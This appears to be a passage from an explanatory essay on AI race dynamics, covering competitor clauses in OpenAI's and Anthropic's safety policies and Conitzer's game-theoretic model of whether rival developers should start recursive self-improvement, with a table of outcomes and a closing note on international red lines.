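A strict standard limits only the developers who accept it. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI may change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI's framework sets conditions for such a change, including a public announcement and a judgement that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's February rewrite of that policy as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

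People often describe this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither went ahead. Conitzer tested that description with a simple game. Two players each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1, but each process started causes both players an expected damage of *r*.

If the risks from two processes add up, each player gets 1 − 2*r* when both start. A player who starts alone gets 1 − *r*, and the other gets −*r*. Starting therefore changes a player's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does. If *r* is below 1, both players start. If *r* is between one half and 1, this leaves both worse off than if neither had started, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If *r* is above 1, starting makes a player's own result worse, so neither should start even if the other does.

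The game changes if the players face a single shared risk, perhaps because recursive self-improvement either always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody knows which. A second process then adds no danger, so a player whose rival has already started benefits from starting too. If *r* is above 1, there are two stable outcomes, in which both players start or neither does.

Conitzer compares this second game to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. One neighbour's candles could burn down the whole house, so if one lights candles, the other gains nothing by going without. He thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions of the game. The middle column of the table extends his calculation to a case where the second process adds half as much damage as the first.

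| Outcome | Risks add up | Second process adds half | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start, and both gain | *r* below 0.5 | *r* below 0.67 | *r* below 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.5 to 1 | 0.67 to 1 | Never |
| Flammable house | Never | 1 to 2 | *r* above 1 |
| Neither starts, whatever the other does | *r* above 1 | *r* above 2 | Never |

A developer who says "our rivals will do it anyway" is therefore making a claim about how the risks combine. If *r* is above 1, the argument works only if a second process adds little danger. If two processes each have an independent 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 19%, so joining in almost doubles the danger. The argument works only if the risks have a common cause, such as a flaw in training methods that all developers share.

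The two games also call for different kinds of agreement. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by cheating even when sure the other will comply, so an agreement needs penalties. In the flammable house, each player prefers to hold back as long as the other does, so reliable verification might be enough. The hardware that Brakel wants governments to fund would help more in the second case.

Players may also disagree about *r*. If one government thinks *r* is 0.5 and another thinks it is 1.5, the optimistic government starts under either version of the game. With one shared risk, the cautious government then does better by starting too, even though it expects a worse result than if neither had started.

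Conitzer finds it odd that the neighbours in the flammable house would end up with the bad outcome, since the natural default is not to light candles. His best explanation is habit, because they always used small candles that did no harm and still expect each other to light candles now that only large ones are for sale. AI developers have similarly grown used to everyone pushing ahead. He suggests that people could turn a gradual slide into a clear choice by defining a red line. Campaigners want a common threshold for the same purpose.

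Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories of the September 21 call. At the UN that week, President Trump said his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Without American support, an international threshold would not bind OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in their home country.
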